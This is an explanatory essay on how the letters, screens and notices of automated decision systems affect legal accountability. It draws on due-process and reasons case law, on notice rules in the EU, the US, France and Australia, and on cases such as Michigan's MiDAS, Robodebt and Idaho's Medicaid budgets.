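# Interface design as part of accountability for automated decisions

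## What the interface is, and what notice and reasons are for

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes using a score, ranking or recommendation from software. Welfare agencies, immigration offices, banks and employers all make such decisions. The person affected usually deals with the software only through a form, a letter, a web page with a deadline or perhaps a telephone queue. The official who signs the decision sees little more than a number on a screen and some buttons. Here, "interface" means everything through which people deal with the system, including its screens, letters, forms, defaults, buttons and time limits.

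Courts have spent most of a century working out what notice and reasons a public authority must give people when it decides against them. Both reach people through the interface, so a choice that looks like layout, such as which database field a letter template prints, can determine whether a legal right is of any use.

### One refused claim

An invented case helps define the terms. Ms Dunne cooks part-time in a school, has one child and applies to her state for help with the rent. The programme's income limit for a household of two is $1,900 a month. She earns $1,310 a month and enters that on the form.

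The agency's system then pulls wage records from a state payroll database. Her school recently moved its payroll to an outside contractor, and the database now lists her wage twice, once under the school district and once under the contractor. A model compares the records with the form and returns a score of 87 out of 100 for the likelihood that she is ineligible. The agency has set the system to recommend refusal at 70 and above.

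The company that built the model is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to decide about people. Ms Dunne is the affected person. A wrapper is an application that calls another company's model and adds its own instructions, data, filters and user interface. If the product had been a wrapper, a third organisation would have been involved in her case.

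The recommendation goes to a reviewer, the official who must check, approve or change the system's output. His screen shows the score in red, the recommendation, and a bar chart in which the longest bar is labelled "income discrepancy". The chart is an explanation display, which is text, a chart or a tool that shows a person how a system reached its output. Opening the wage records takes two clicks, and confirming the refusal takes one. Choosing an override, meaning a decision that departs from the system's output, opens a box for a written justification. He has forty cases to clear that day, and he confirms the refusal.

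A template now produces a letter that gives notice and carries the statement of reasons. Notice means telling the affected person that the agency is about to decide or has decided, that it used software, and what they can do about the decision. The statement of reasons is the decision-maker's account of the grounds for this particular decision. The reviewer's bar chart would not do as a statement of reasons because it describes what moved a score, and the legal ground for refusing rent support is income above $1,900, not a high score.

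If Ms Dunne appeals, a hearing officer will review her claim from the beginning, and she would probably win if she sent her payslips. Whether she sends them depends on whether she learns that the agency counted her wage twice.

### Notice and a hearing

The United States Constitution forbids government from taking a person's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule to welfare payments. New York City had been cutting off recipients its staff thought ineligible. After some of them sued, the city adopted a procedure in which a caseworker discussed the doubts with the recipient and the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could add a written statement.

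The Court found no constitutional fault in the letter and thought that a letter combined with a conversation was probably the best way to reach recipients. It faulted the procedure because recipients could never speak to the official who made the final decision. Most of them lacked the schooling to argue well in writing and could not get professional help, and they could not adjust a written statement to the official's concerns. A hearing had to fit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Before stopping payments, the city therefore owed recipients timely notice detailing its reasons, a chance to confront adverse witnesses and argue in person, and an impartial decider who would state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence. The Court required these protections in advance because a person wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on during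 the dispute.

Justice Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe and mostly could not recover. He expected agencies to respond by investigating people for longer before admitting them to the rolls. That prediction bears on Ms Dunne, who is an applicant. *Goldberg* concerned people already on the rolls, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although lower federal courts have mostly held that they do.

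Six years later the justices declined to extend the full hearing to disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out the test that American courts still use to decide how much procedure is due. A court weighs three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
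- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would cost.

One can read this as a rough inequality in which a safeguard is due when the number of errors it prevents, multiplied by the harm from each, exceeds the burden of providing it. The Court did not say how much weight each factor should get, and it judged the risk of error across cases in general rather than rare exceptions.

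Eldridge lost partly because of how the state agency had communicated with him in writing. It had sent him a detailed questionnaire that identified the information it needed, and a local office was available to help. Before stopping payment, it wrote to him with its tentative conclusion and its reasons. The procedure also entitled recipients to a summary of the evidence, allowed a representative to read the whole file and left time to reply. Eldridge's reply disputed one medical point, saying that he had arthritis of the spine and not a strained back. The Court thought this procedure let people aim their arguments at the exact issues that mattered to the official, which New York's procedure had not. Disability decisions also depended mainly on medical reports, which are better suited to writing than disputes over who is telling the truth. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the interruption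 in payments had led to foreclosure on the Eldridge home and repossession of the furniture, and had left the family sleeping in one bed.

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Depending on the base, the reversal rate ranged from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall. The low figure divides late reversals by all denials, so it treats denials that nobody appealed as correct. A letter that discourages appeals will lower this rate without correcting any mistakes, so the rate is a poor measure of accuracy in any system whose letters people cannot understand.

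Under the test, Ms Dunne has a clearer case for a better letter than for a hearing. The agency already holds both wage entries, and printing them in the letter costs almost nothing per case. Ms Dunne is best placed to spot the duplicate because she earns the wage.

### Reasons that bind the agency

Notice would be of little use if the agency could give different reasons later. The rule against this comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Commission, the federal securities regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let that stock share equally in the new company. It based the refusal on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about the duties of managers, but the Court found no such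 rule in the precedents. The Commission's lawyers then argued that the order made sense anyway, given the agency's long experience with reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, even if it was sound, because the Commission had not based its decision on it. Justice Frankfurter wrote that an agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

Courts treat agencies more strictly here than they treat legislatures or lower courts. As Kevin Stack notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. Justice Black, in dissent again, thought the majority was only making the Commission "use more words". He had some support from what followed, since the Commission reissued its order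 with fuller reasoning and the Court upheld it in 1947. The rule matters more for a benefit claimant. If the agency refuses Ms Dunne for excess income, it cannot defend the refusal in court on the ground that her lease was unsigned.

Canadian courts based the duty to give reasons on fairness. The common law traditionally imposed no general duty on officials to give reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999) changed that for decisions of great importance to the person and for those that carry a statutory right of appeal. Ms Baker had asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. A junior officer summarised her file and recommended refusal, and a senior officer refused without writing reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent the junior officer's notes, which the judges accepted as the reasons for the decision.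 The notes linked her psychiatric illness, her work as a domestic and the number of her children to a conclusion that she would burden the welfare system for life. The officer had written the number of children in capitals. Her psychiatrist's letter supported the opposite conclusion. The judges found that a reasonable reader would see bias in the notes, and they set the decision aside even though the senior officer had not written them.

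As with a model and a reviewer, one party recommends and another signs. The judges held that the duty to be impartial covers everyone with a significant part in the decision, including subordinates. They could apply it because the junior officer had written sentences that Ms Baker's lawyer could quote, which would not have been possible if he had recorded only a score, such as 87.

The Supreme Court of Canada also took the objections to requiring reasons seriously. Writing them takes time and money, and it may make officials less candid. The court responded by being flexible about form, so rough notes could serve as reasons. Twenty years later, in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the court confirmed that fairness does not require reasons for every administrative decision. Where it does, the decision-maker must use those reasons to justify the outcome to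 the people it affects, and it is not enough that the outcome could be justified. Some of the judges would not have gone as far as the majority, because they feared that courts would search reasons line by line for errors.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights groups these duties under a right to good administration. People have the right to be heard before the administration takes an individual measure against them and the right to see their own file, and the administration must give reasons for its decisions. The article applies to the EU's own institutions. National authorities owe comparable duties under general principles of EU law when they apply EU law, and under national law otherwise.

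### Four purposes

Four purposes recur in these judgments. The first is discipline. An official who has to set out the steps from evidence to conclusion may notice that one is missing, and the judges in *Baker* thought that writing reasons might by itself produce a better decision.

Reasons also show respect for the person. The same judges wrote that it would be unfair not to tell someone why a decision so critical to their future went the way it did. Where the consequences are especially harsh, *Vavilov* also requires the reasons to show that the decision-maker considered those consequences. Administrative Law Matters' *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, a guide for people who write such decisions, therefore advises them to set out the party's main arguments and their reasons for rejecting them.

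For Ms Dunne, the most important purpose of notice and reasons is to let her challenge the decision. The recipients in *Goldberg* were disputing mistaken facts and misapplied rules, and nobody can correct a factual mistake without knowing which facts the agency relied on. Finally, reasons make court review possible, since a judge who may uphold an order only on the agency's own grounds needs to know what those grounds were.

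An interface can serve some of these purposes and fail others. A thorough record in the agency's file may make the official more careful and satisfy a judge, but still give the claimant nothing to respond to. A courteous letter may make her feel respected while leaving out the one figure she could have corrected. The purposes also rest, so far, on judges' expectations about how people behave. The court in *Baker* relied on earlier judgments and legal scholarship, not experiments, for the claim that reasons improve decisions and make people feel fairly treated.

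### Public bodies and private firms

These doctrines bind only public authorities. Due process, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Mathews*, constrains "governmental decisions". If a private landlord bought the same model and turned Ms Dunne away as a tenant, she could not invoke *Goldberg*, and no court would apply *Chenery* to hold the landlord to the grounds he first gave her. Private firms owe only the notice and reasons that statutes require. American lenders, for instance, must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but a firm that no such statute covers may refuse people without explanation.

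When an agency buys a model, the agency still makes the decision and keeps its constitutional duties. The developer knows how the system works and may have designed the reviewer's screen and the letter template as well as the model, but it owes Ms Dunne nothing under these cases. Her rights under them are against the agency, which may not know how the system works.

### An early application to software

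Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied this body of law to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Her main examples were benefit systems built from coded rules. In Colorado, programmers translating policy into code put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's system, which changed the policy without anyone intending or announcing it. American administrative law protects people from general rules through publication and public comment, and from individual decisions through notice and a hearing. The Colorado errors got past both protections because they worked as general rules that nobody had published, and the agency could not explain to claimants, in its letters, rules it did not know it had.

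Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that notices could report them. She wanted hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a machine's output, and to learn about automation bias, the tendency to follow that output even when other evidence contradicts it. She also argued that courts should apply *Mathews* differently to software, because one expert examination of a program, though expensive relative to one person's benefit, can uncover a defect that may affect thousands of claims. That argument has grown stronger since, and a federal court in Idaho later applied due process to a formula that set disability budgets.

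Her audit trail works less well for newer systems. A rule-based program can log that it applied the income limit, but a statistical model applies no such rule, so its log would hold the inputs and a score. The inputs would be enough for Ms Dunne, since her whole case depends on two identical wages.

### The same refusal in two letters

Suppose that the agency has two templates. The data, the score, the reviewer's click and the right of appeal are the same in both. The first template produces this:

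> We have refused your application for Rent Support. You do not meet the eligibility criteria. Reason: R14 (income verification). We considered all the information available to us. You may request reconsideration within 30 days of the date of this letter. Visit our website for details.

The second produces this:

> We have refused your application for Rent Support because we calculated your income for March as $2,620. The limit for a household of two is $1,900. We added wages of $1,310 from Northfield School District and $1,310 from Brightline Payroll Services. Both figures come from state payroll records. Our computer system compared them with your form and recommended refusal, and an officer approved it. If either figure is wrong, you can send us a payslip or a note from your employer by May 14. You can use the enclosed envelope, or call the number above and explain. You can also ask for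 a hearing and speak to the person who will decide.

With the second letter, Ms Dunne will see the mistake in under a minute. She knows which fact to dispute and what evidence would settle it, and she can do so without writing a long argument. The agency has also committed itself to a reason for its decision, so if it later gives a different one, a court can compare the two.

The first letter gives her a reason code, a short standard phrase that in credit scoring names a factor that lowered a person's score. Her code, "income verification", could mean that her income was too high, that a document was missing or that the agency suspected a second job. Because she cannot tell which, she may well send the same form again, and the agency can decide at the appeal which one it meant. The letter would probably be inadequate under Canadian law. Canadian Lawyer's *Recent F.C. ruling held that SCC's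 decision in Vavilov raised the bar* describes a judgment that relied on an older test, which requires a decision-maker to set out its findings of fact and the main evidence for them. Reciting submissions and stating a conclusion is not enough. But a court can apply that test only if somebody challenges the letter.

The better template does not guarantee that officials take care over a decision. An official who had to type out two identical wages would probably stop and wonder why they matched. Software can fill in the same two lines without anyone reading them. The claimant can still use those lines, but when no one has read them, the agency loses the discipline that judges expect to come from writing reasons.

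With the first template, the agency would still meet every item on a checklist, since it sent a notice, named a reason, had an official approve the refusal and offered an appeal. But Ms Dunne can find out about the second wage only by getting her file, which the letter does not mention. She has thirty days to do so, and they began before the letter reached her.

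## Telling people that a decision was made and that software was used

An agency that gives notice chooses when to give it, where to put it and which channel to use, as well as how to word it. A well-worded notice can still fail if it arrives late, is hard to find or goes through the wrong channel. Ms Dunne lost days while her letter was in the post, and better wording would not have prevented that.

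The agency could tell her on the application form that it uses software, tell her in the refusal letter, or tell her only if she asks. A line on the form about checks against payroll records might have prompted her to attach her payslips. But it could not have shown her the duplicate wage, because nobody had run the comparison yet. A notice in the refusal letter reaches her when she knows that something has gone wrong and has a figure to check. Information given only on request helps only people who are already suspicious enough to ask.

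Place is where the notice appears, for instance beside the submit button, in the decision letter or in a privacy policy on the agency's website. The channel might be post, email, text message or an inbox behind a login. Letters can miss people who have moved, and an online inbox works only for people who still have a reason to log in.

Knowing that a decision was made does not tell people that software was used. The use of software matters less to Ms Dunne than the second wage does, but it is still useful to know about. If the change of payroll contractor caused the system to make an error in her case, it probably caused the same error for other cooks at her school, and they can discover the pattern only if they know that one system handled all their claims. Several laws also give people special rights when a decision is automated, but people cannot use those rights if they do not know that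 software made the decision.

### Where each law puts the notice

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that collects data from a person must tell them at that point about any automated decision-making, with meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences (Article 13). If the data comes from elsewhere, such as payroll records, the organisation usually has up to a month to tell them (Article 14). People can also get the same information by asking for it (Article 15). These duties apply to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice read that category broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. None of the three articles requires the organisation to mention the software in a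 refusal.

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that officials make with a system's help. Article 26(11) requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including many used in welfare, hiring and credit, to tell people that they are subject to the use of such a system. It does not specify when, where or how deployers must tell them. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

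In France, Article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration requires an explicit notice on any individual decision that an authority bases on an algorithm. The notice must give the purpose of the processing and tell people that they can ask for its rules and main characteristics. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void, which gives authorities their own reason to check that their templates include it.

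*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the notice rules that take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's notice must come at or before the collection of the data and cover the right to opt out, the right of access, the categories of data that affect the output, the human's role, and the alternative process for people who opt out. It is required only when software substantially replaces human decision-making at a business above certain size thresholds. Colorado requires a shorter first notice and a second one after a bad outcome, and the software need only have materially influenced the decision.

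Australia requires the least disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the types of decisions the programs make, but they need not send anything to the people affected (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeks input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision-making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the threshold is low, because a program counts if what it does is substantially and directly related to a decision that could significantly affect someone.

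| Law | When | Where | Main content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | At collection, or usually within a month if the data come from elsewhere | Usually a privacy notice | Existence of automated decisions, their logic and likely consequences | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | After a request, usually within a month | Reply to the person | The same, with a copy of the data | May 2018 |
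| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Unspecified | Unspecified | Use of a high-risk AI system | 2 December 2027 |
| French code, L311-3-1 | With the decision | On the decision itself | Use and purpose of the algorithm, right to ask for its rules | 2017 |
| California | At or before collection | Prominent notice to the consumer | How the system works, opt-out and access rights | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, first notice | Before use | A public posting or nearby link is enough | Use of the software, how to learn more | 1 January 2027 |
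| Colorado, second notice | Within 30 days of an adverse decision | Disclosure to the person | The decision, the software's role, the person's rights | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| Australia | No set moment | Privacy policy | Kinds of data and decisions | 10 December 2026 |

Only the French rule guarantees that someone in Ms Dunne's position would read about the software on the refusal itself. Colorado's second notice may arrive separately, so a landlord could refuse a tenant on the first day and send the disclosure on the thirtieth, when a thirty-day period for disputing the refusal would be over.

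### Colorado's Act and the hold on it

Colorado's rule is what remains of a more ambitious law. In 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, which aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and later delayed its start to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to strike it down on constitutional grounds. The U.S. Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that the state's Attorney General joined xAI and the department that day in asking the court to pause enforcement. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's intervention as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025.

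The governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* reports that it dropped the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programmes. The new Act concentrates on disclosure. A deployer can give the required prior notice through a prominent public posting. After an adverse decision about work, housing, credit or another listed subject, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. It must also offer a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the data.

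The Attorney General has to fill in the details by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would even set a minimum type size of 12 points on paper. A deployer with two ways of reaching a person, such as email and post, would have to use both. It would also have to write in the language it normally uses with that person and accept requests for information at any hour.

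The draft's own examples fall short of plain notice. Its sample label for the link to a person's rights offers instructions for exercising "Consumer Rights under the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act". A refused applicant would not guess from this label that a human might look at her case again. In the sample notice for a refused housing grant, the organisation gives its income limit of $75,000 but not the income it calculated for the applicant. Ms Dunne would learn from such a notice that she was over the limit, but not by how much or according to whose records.

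Ms Dunne would learn more by following the link. The draft requires a deployer to name each source of data, including the original source behind any intermediary, and the name of an unfamiliar payroll contractor is the clue she needs. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that firms with many vendors cannot trace every source and should be able to give categories such as "public records" instead. That may well be true of some firms, but she would learn from a category only that the agency had looked at employment data, which she could have assumed. The Attorney General kept the requirement to name sources in a revised draft of 6 October and, as far as public reporting shows, had not issued final rules by late November.

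When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, no one will at first be able to enforce its notice duties. A magistrate judge barred the Attorney General from opening investigations or cases under the 2024 law, or any replacement enacted in that session, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April. xAI has until twenty-eight days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. The bar protects all conduct up to fourteen days after the court rules on that request, so a company that sends no notices in January 2027 will probably never face a penalty for that month. Individuals cannot enforce the notice duties either, because the Act reserves their enforcement to the Attorney General and creates no new right to sue.

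Enforcement may stay light once the hold ends. Until 2030, the Attorney General must normally give violators sixty days to fix a violation, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time position for enforcement. Crenshaw still found the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

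### Uber's deactivated drivers

European notice requirements have been in force for longer, and the Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber shows how a regulator applies them. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and the ratings passengers gave them. It suspended a driver's account when it flagged possible fraud or a rating below the threshold, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. No human assessed the case before the driver's income from Uber stopped.

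According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, observes that a message announcing a deactivation does not meet the duty to inform drivers. The driver learns that he has lost his account, but not which rule led to the decision. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The authority did not divide the fine between the two breaches, so the share for poor notice is unknown. Fuller notice would not have made the deactivations lawful, since the first breach concerned the lack of human involvement.

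The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue complained to the French regulator, which passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. Few drivers could have pursued a multinational across a border alone. An organisation that collects complaints can see that many people lost their accounts in the same way, and a notice may be worth having for that purpose even if most drivers skim it.

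### Michigan's questionnaires

In Michigan, the notice itself produced false findings of fraud. In 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated a discrepancy as possible fraud. The system created some of these discrepancies itself by spreading a worker's wages for a quarter evenly over all the weeks, including weeks when the worker had no job.

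In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described what the system did next. It put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Another was why they had believed they were entitled to the money, with a list of answers to choose from. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system found fraud by default and issued a determination, which the claimant had thirty days to appeal.

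Many of these people had stopped claiming months or years before, so they had no reason to open the account. Those who did open it faced a question about their intentions before anyone had told them which week or wage was in dispute, so an innocent claimant could deny the fraud but had no figure to correct. By the time someone's tax refund was seized to collect the penalty, the appeal period had often expired. According to *Technology and Public Law*, the penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and 1,100 of the accused filed for bankruptcy.

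That account gives an error rate of 93%. The figure comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 findings that the software had made alone. According to Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), the completed review found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. That makes roughly 44,000 false findings in all. These are error rates among findings of fraud, not among all claims. The rate was lower where staff took part, but an employee who opened a case with no reply in it had little more information than the software did.

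In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed not to use the automated functions without human review. Colorado's new Act probably would not cover a similar system, because its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Legislators have a reason for such exclusions, since detailed notices can teach cheats what to avoid. But the claimants in Michigan needed to know only which of their own wages the agency doubted, and that would tell a cheat nothing new about his wages.

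### Australia's Robodebt letters

Australia's welfare agency made much the same arithmetic mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost his job and then claimed benefits until June, truthfully reporting no income. His average income for the year would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the agency would calculate that he had concealed A$13,000 while on benefits.

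The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, examined the letters and the online portal as well as the arithmetic. The first letter asked people to confirm or update their income online but did not explain the averaging. Early versions left out the telephone number of the team that handled these reviews, which steered people to the portal. The portal showed them the annual total from the tax office. That total was often correct, but a person who confirmed it without adding a fortnightly breakdown helped create a debt they did not owe. If someone did not reply, the agency averaged the income anyway. Letters also went to old addresses, so some people first heard of the debt from a collection agency.

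Previously, staff had often obtained pay details from employers before raising a debt. Under the scheme, former claimants had to find payslips from several years earlier. *Technology and Public Law* reports that callers could wait on hold for eight hours. The scheme produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 600,000 people, and in 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared the basis for such debts unlawful.

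A clearer letter might have ended averaging sooner, though it would not have made it lawful. To describe the calculation honestly, the agency would have had to write that it had assumed the same pay in every fortnight of the year. Anyone who had worked for only half the year would have known at once that the assumption was false, and the officials who approved the text might have realised it too.

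Australia's new rule would not require that sentence, because the agency could comply by adding a general description of its data-matching to its privacy policy. An earlier duty to publish information about decision-making has had little effect. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that a regulator reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that 17%, or about four, disclosed that they did so.

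### Whether people read notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, would expect little from most of these laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argued that legislators keep requiring disclosures that rarely help people make better decisions. For a disclosure to work, the legislator must choose the right information, the firm must present it well, and people must notice, read, understand and act on it. Most people stop early in that sequence because they dislike making unfamiliar decisions and each notice competes for attention with all the others they receive. Simplifying one notice does not reduce the number of others, and adding detail makes the important line harder to find.

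They argue that legislators persist because disclosure costs the public budget almost nothing and offends few people, so it can take the place of stricter rules. Colorado fits this rather well, since its legislature gave up the duty of care and the impact assessments but kept the notices.

Good evidence on whether a better notice changes what people do comes from outside AI. New York City police issue summonses for minor offences such as drinking in public, and someone who misses the court date faces an arrest warrant. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah studied two changes, the first of which was a new summons form. The old form looked like a record of the offence, and the court details were easy to miss. The new one put the court date and place at the top and warned of the warrant in bold type. The share of people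 who failed to appear fell from about 47% to about 41%, a relative fall of 13%.

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive either text messages before their court date or no messages. About 38% of people who got no messages failed to appear, compared with 30% of those who got them, a 21% reduction. The result for the form is a little less certain, because the researchers compared summonses from before and after officers switched forms instead of assigning the forms at random. Still, thousands of people behaved differently because the form's layout changed, while the law, the penalty and the court stayed the same.

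This counts against the strong version of the objection, that people ignore official paper whatever it looks like. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly answer that a summons is an easy case, because it requires one action on one day and the reader does not have to weigh anything. About four in ten people with the new form still did not come. The researchers also did not test whether anyone could use a form to find a mistake in an official calculation, which is what Ms Dunne has to do.

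The objection is therefore most convincing against Australia's privacy-policy entry, which relies on people looking for information before they have any reason to want it. California's notice has a similar weakness because people get a long explanation while they are busy filling in a form and have not yet lost anything. A notice on the refusal itself is closer to the summons because the reader already has a problem and can learn from the page what to do about it and by when. Ms Dunne's second letter, for example, asks for one payslip by 14 May.

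Each of the six laws requires an organisation to inform people at most once or twice, and none requires a reminder before the time to object runs out. The agency has Ms Dunne's telephone number on her application and could text her a reminder a week before the deadline for a few cents.

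## What counts as an adequate reason

A reminder might prompt Ms Dunne to return to her letter in time, but it would not help if the letter gave her nothing to dispute. Several courts have had to decide how much an authority must explain when software produced the result. In one of the earliest cases, the authority had enclosed pages of calculations, but the judge could not find a reason in them.

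### Idaho's budget letters

Idaho uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to pay for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor visits the person, fills in a six-page inventory of needs and enters the answers on a computer form. The software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, made further adjustments and exported the total into a letter.

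After the state cut some of these budgets in 2011, the recipients sued, and the state asked a federal court to approve its standard letter. The letter gave the new budget and attributed it to "a formula". The state enclosed the completed inventory, the spreadsheet and a guide to the columns. One recipient, K.S., had lost $8,668.41, about a fifth of her budget. The state argued that she could learn why by comparing the spreadsheet with the previous year's. Judge B. Lynn Winmill made the comparison himself and reported in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) that he could not find the reason, and that nothing in the forms suggested her needs had changed.

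The guide did describe the method. If the calculated budget differed from the previous year's by more than 25%, the software used an upper or lower figure instead. In the guide's example, a person who had received $32,000 and whose needs now came to $40,800 would get $24,000. Anyone who worked through the arithmetic could see that a higher assessed need might lead to a cut, but a care coordinator later told the court that most of her clients could not read the letter.

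The recipients wanted the letter to explain any change in their budgets. The state objected that this would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions, because the software filled in each letter from a single record that held no history. But a former assessor wrote that whoever reassessed a person already knew which answers had changed and why, and could note it in half an hour or less. Her example was a guardian's report that the person could now do laundry with supervision. Winmill accepted that explanations would cost something but thought the state had priced a much longer one than the law required. He rejected the letter and asked for a brief summary of whatever had changed in the person's life or in the system. System changes included new weights in the formula and the switch to an upper or lower figure.

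A federal appeals court agreed in 2015, holding that people need enough detail to "prepare a responsive defense", Courthouse News reported. By then the state was moving toward a third version of the letter, with boxes for the assessor to tick. One box covered any change that the assessor had "observed or verified". Winmill pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) that an assessor who relied on somebody else's remark could tick this box and write nothing, so the recipient wouldn't know what the assessor had relied on. He sketched a replacement with separate boxes and a space that the assessor had to fill in after ticking "verified".

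In the same judgment, Winmill examined the software behind the letters. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with to build the tool. Officials estimated that it set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of people. Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state had abolished that step. Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, so even a perfect letter would only have explained a bad calculation accurately. The state agreed in 2016 to build a new system. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group behind the case, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

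### The public notice in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then gave the calculation to an algorithm. A nurse still asked the questions, but software sorted each person into a group, and the group determined the hours. Seven recipients sued. They could see their new number of hours, but the nurse who had visited them could no longer adjust it. Justia's summary of the state supreme court's 2017 decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, includes the recipients' estimate that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. The court upheld a temporary order protecting them from the new system.

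Before adopting the algorithm, the department had to publish a notice of the proposed rule, a document that most recipients had probably never seen. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the judge found in May 2018 that this notice did not refer to the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly.

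The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it later the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The newspaper later reported that the judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two. The judge's original ruling had not required the department to explain any one person's hours, so the department could comply by adopting its rule again.

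### Houston's teachers

Idaho could have fixed its letter by adding a sentence or two, but that would not have been enough in Houston. From 2011 the city's school district rated teachers partly with software from SAS, a private company. The software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

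Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of their students with the share of teaching that the software credited to them. They did not receive the program or the scores of the other students whom the software used for comparison. SAS kept its program secret even from the district, as Education Week (2017) notes, and the district never audited the results. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, but he still could not reproduce the scores.

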